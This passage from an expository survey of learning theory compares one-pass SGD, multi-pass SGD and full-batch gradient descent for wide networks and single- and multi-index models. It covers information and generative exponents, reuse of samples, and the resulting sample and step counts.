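SGD needs about 22 passes here, which is about a twentieth of the gradient evaluations GD uses. It takes more than one pass because the bound contains a term of order η, which comes from the noise in the last parameter vector. The step size must therefore be at most n^(−(b−1)/b), while ηT must reach n^(a/b).

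The extra passes may be due to this version of SGD rather than to networks, since averaged SGD needs only one pass on easy regression problems. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Nitanda and Suzuki that gives the same rate for two-layer networks after one pass of averaged SGD, but requires width exponential in n. The extra passes nearly disappear when the eigenvalues decay slowly. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in ten dimensions, the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network fall like i^(−10/9). With b = a + 1, SGD needs about 16,000 steps for 10,000 examples.

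With a smooth activation, the squared difference between the trained network and its regression counterpart is of order (ηT)⁴/m for GD. Setting this approximation error equal to the minimax rate gives the width in the table. In the proof, a ReLU network approaches its limiting kernel more slowly, at a rate of m^(−1/6) instead of m^(−1/2), which triples the exponent in the required width. But the ReLU width requirement grows only polynomially with the number of layers, while the one for smooth activations grows exponentially.

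The GD theorems also require large samples. For a = 2, b = 3 and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem for smooth activations applies only from about 3 trillion examples, and the theorem for ReLU only from about 200 million. The figures for n = 10,000 therefore illustrate how the requirements scale and are not guarantees. In practice, the approximation may hold at much smaller widths. In a small regression experiment with five-dimensional inputs, Zhou and colleagues trained networks of width 64 to 512 with GD. Wider networks had predictions and test error closer to those of the kernel method.

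### Wide networks barely learn features

The main objection to these results is that training hardly changes the networks' hidden units. In the shallow network with a million hidden units and ηT = 100, the whole weight matrix moves a distance of order 10, so a typical unit's weight vector moves only about 0.01. The output can still change a lot because a million small changes add up, but each unit still responds to almost the same random pattern as before training.

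Lei and colleagues describe their result as outside the NTK regime because the step size does not have to shrink as the network gets wider. But at the width they require, the network still stays close to its linear approximation, with outputs that differ by at most order ηT/sqrt(m), or 0.1 in this example. The objection therefore applies to their result as well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is restricted to the NTK regime and leave networks that learn substantial features as an open problem.

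Methods with fixed features can need very many samples. Suppose the input has 100 coordinates and the target is a cubic function of the input's position along one unknown direction. The kernel of a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights treats all directions alike, so a method that uses it has to estimate the coefficients of about 170,000 cubic terms, which takes at least a comparable number of examples. A method that finds the direction has only 100 numbers to estimate.

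### The information exponent

A single-index model makes this problem precise. The input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is

`y = h(⟨θ★, x⟩)`

where θ★ is an unknown direction of length 1 and h is a function of one variable. The simplest learner is a single neuron, σ(⟨w, x⟩), with w also of length 1. Its progress depends on the overlap q = ⟨w, θ★⟩. A random start has an overlap of about 1/sqrt(d) in size, and weak recovery means reaching an overlap that does not shrink as d grows.

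Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that one number, the information exponent k, largely determines how long one-pass SGD takes. To define it, write h as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under the Gaussian distribution. After the constant, the first four are

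`H_1 = u,   H_2 = u² − 1,   H_3 = u³ − 3u,   H_4 = u⁴ − 6u² + 3`

The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which h(u) is correlated with H_k(u). It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for u², and 3 for H_3.

Suppose SGD minimises the correlation loss, −yσ(⟨w, x⟩). Its population value is a constant minus a sum of terms c_j·q^j, and the terms with j < k are zero. Early in training, when q is small, the slope is therefore proportional to q^(k−1), which is tiny if k is large. A step of size η raises q on average by order ηq^(k−1).

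The step size cannot be large enough to compensate. The gradient on one example has length about sqrt(d) and points almost entirely in directions that do not increase q. A step therefore lengthens w by a factor of about 1 + η²d/2, and scaling w back to length 1 reduces q by an amount of order η²dq. For the gain in q to exceed this loss, η must be at most of order q^(k−2)/d for k ≥ 2. At the start, where q = 1/sqrt(d), this limit is of order d^(−k/2).

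With this step size, doubling the initial overlap takes about d^(k−1) steps. For k > 2, the slope then steepens quickly, so later doublings take fewer steps and the total is still of order d^(k−1). For k = 2, each doubling takes about d steps and of order log d doublings are needed, so the total is of order d log d. For k = 1, the total is of order d. For example, if d = 100 and k = 3, the initial overlap is about 0.1 and the step size is 0.001. Each step then adds about 0.00001 to the overlap, so doubling it takes about 10,000 steps.

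For one-pass SGD, these step counts are also sample counts. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) reduced them from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2) by running one-pass SGD on a smoothed version of the loss (*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*). The new count matches a lower bound for methods that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input.

The original analysis assumes steps small enough for SGD to behave almost like gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) points out that practical SGD often behaves differently, and that keeping w on the sphere can also change the dynamics. It finds that ordinary SGD without that constraint still needs about d^(k−1) iterations when k is at least 2, up to logarithmic factors.

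### What happens when SGD uses an example twice

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, showed that two gradient computations on the same example can avoid this limit. Take a neuron whose output is Aσ(⟨w, x⟩), where A is +1 or −1, and write s = ⟨w, x⟩. The gradient of the correlation loss is

`−A y σ′(s) x`

It depends on the label only through the factor y, so one-pass SGD can only pick up correlations between y itself and functions of x. Now take a trial step of size ρ along the negative gradient and compute the score on the same example again:

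`s_new = s + ρ A y σ′(s) ‖x‖²`

In d dimensions, ‖x‖² is about d. Even a very small trial step, ρ = ρ_0/d, therefore changes the score by about ρ_0·A·y·σ′(s), which does not shrink as d grows. The gradient at the new point is

`−A y σ′(s + ρ_0 A y σ′(s)) x`

The label now also appears inside σ′. Expanding this in powers of ρ_0 gives terms with y², y³ and so on. The second gradient therefore acts like a gradient on transformed labels, which can have a lower information exponent.

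For h = H_3, the label y = u³ − 3u is uncorrelated with both u and u² − 1. But the average of y³u is

`E[u¹⁰ − 9u⁸ + 27u⁶ − 27u⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324`

The cubed label is therefore correlated with u itself, and the effective exponent falls from 3 to 1. The smallest exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve is called the generative exponent. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that for polynomial h, the generative exponent is 1 if h is not even and at most 2 if h is even. Polynomial transformations are enough to achieve this.

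Their algorithm starts each real update from the original w and uses the gradient at the trial point. If the exponent after transformation is 1, weak recovery takes order d updates, and if it is 2, the proof gives order d(log d)². Each update uses a new example and two gradient evaluations. For one random neuron, the guarantee covers only about half of the possible starts, but with several neurons at least one very probably succeeds. Ignoring constants, the number of examples for d = 100 is:

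| Target | One-pass SGD | One pass, smoothed loss | Each example used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_3 | d² = 10,000 | d^1.5 = 1,000 | d = 100 |
| H_4 | d³ = 1 million | d² = 10,000 | d(log d)² = 2,100 |

In simulations, the method learned H_3 in a number of updates proportional to d, and H_4 in about d log d updates. For ReLU and H_2, which plain SGD already learns efficiently, the method scaled the same way as plain SGD.

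Using an example twice in a row differs from making two passes over a dataset, but Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the effect to carry over because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Steps on other examples should therefore hardly disturb the change the first step made along x. Arnaboldi and colleagues also describe two related results from 2024. Dandi and colleagues proved that two GD steps on the same batch of order d examples are enough for weak recovery of targets that are not even functions. Lee and colleagues also reused examples and recovered the direction fully with a similar number of samples.

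*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* points out, against all three results, that one-pass SGD can achieve the same savings with a loss that transforms the labels. Reusing samples is therefore one way to obtain a better loss, and these results don't show that it has any further advantage.

### Even targets: log d passes instead of log d times as many examples

Transforming the labels cannot lower an even target's exponent below 2, because if h(u) = h(−u), every function of the label is also even and therefore uncorrelated with u. One-pass SGD with small steps needs order d log d examples for such targets, although order d examples contain enough information. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* proves that GD can remove the log d factor by making many passes over the same data.

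The target is the square u², cut off at a constant M. GD minimises the squared loss and starts with w extremely close to zero. While w is small, each step multiplies it by I + ηA, where

`A = (2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ`

For large M and enough examples, this matrix has an eigenvalue of about 6 along θ★ and eigenvalues of about 2 in other directions. The component along θ★ therefore grows faster than the others at every step and dominates after order log d steps. From then on, the distance to θ★ (or −θ★, which fits equally well) shrinks by a constant factor per step. Order d examples and order log d steps are enough for this, so GD can recover the direction exactly.

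The cutoff is essential to the argument. Without it, the largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and that example can produce an eigenvalue of about 4(d/n)·log n in A. With n = d = 10,000, this is 37, compared with 6 from the true direction, so GD would follow that example instead. With M = 8 and n = 10d, no single example can contribute more than about 1.6, whatever the dimension. The paper also proves that for the plain square, with the correlation loss and w on the unit sphere, full-batch gradient flow fails to find the true direction if n is much smaller than d log d.

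The saving is only a factor of log d, or about nine for d = 10,000. The theorem also requires n to be at least a constant times M⁴d, and M⁴ is 4,096 for M = 8. In the paper's experiments with M = 8, ten examples per dimension were enough to find the direction, and the number of steps grew like log d.

### Several directions

Multi-index models depend on a small number of unknown directions instead of one, and some directions can be harder to find than others. For the target x_1 + H_3(x_2), one-pass SGD finds the first direction after order d examples but needs order d² for the second. In Arnaboldi and colleagues' simulations, SGD found both directions after order d examples when it used each example twice. For the product x_1x_2x_3, their method reduced the number of examples needed from about d² to d log d.

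The sign of that product, a parity, remains hard. Its labels are only +1 and −1, so y² is always 1 and y³ is always y, and transforming the labels gives no new information. Adding an easier term can help. For H_4(x_1) + sign(x_1x_2x_3), the simulated method found x_1 in order d log d steps, and then found the other two directions in about as many again. One-pass SGD cannot do this efficiently, because both terms have an information exponent above 2.

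Ordinary multi-pass SGD is harder to analyse than an algorithm that repeats each example immediately. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, derived the exact limiting behaviour of multi-pass SGD over any fixed number of passes as n and d grow in proportion. A fixed number of passes takes order n steps when each step uses one example. Larger batches give the same limit in fewer steps if the batch is a vanishing fraction of the data and the step size grows with the batch size.

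Fan and Wang's equations show that the generative exponent, not the information exponent, determines whether multi-pass SGD can learn the directions from order d examples. This supports the expectation that examples need not repeat back to back. The random choice of examples does not average out in the limit, because SGD uses each one only a few times. In simulations, SGD could therefore reach a different local minimum from gradient flow, with a different error on new data. They leave the long-run behaviour open, so their theory doesn't yet give the number of passes with the lowest error.

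### Extra steps can replace samples

In these models, the number of steps needed for a given n depends on how n compares with d. For H_3 with d = 100, ignoring constants, one pass over 10,000 examples is enough to find the direction. With a few hundred examples, one pass at the usual small step sizes leaves the overlap near its random starting value, but using each example twice can find the direction. No single power of n gives the number of steps in both cases. Finding the direction is only the first stage of learning, so these counts don't guarantee that the excess risk reaches the statistical rate.

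A comparison at fixed n therefore misses part of the trade-off between steps and samples. For the cut-off square, one-pass SGD uses order d log d examples once each, and GD uses order d examples about log d times each. Both take order d log d gradient evaluations, so GD saves examples but not computation, which matters most when data cost more than computing time. For H_3, reusing examples reduces both the number of examples and the number of gradient evaluations from order d² to order d.
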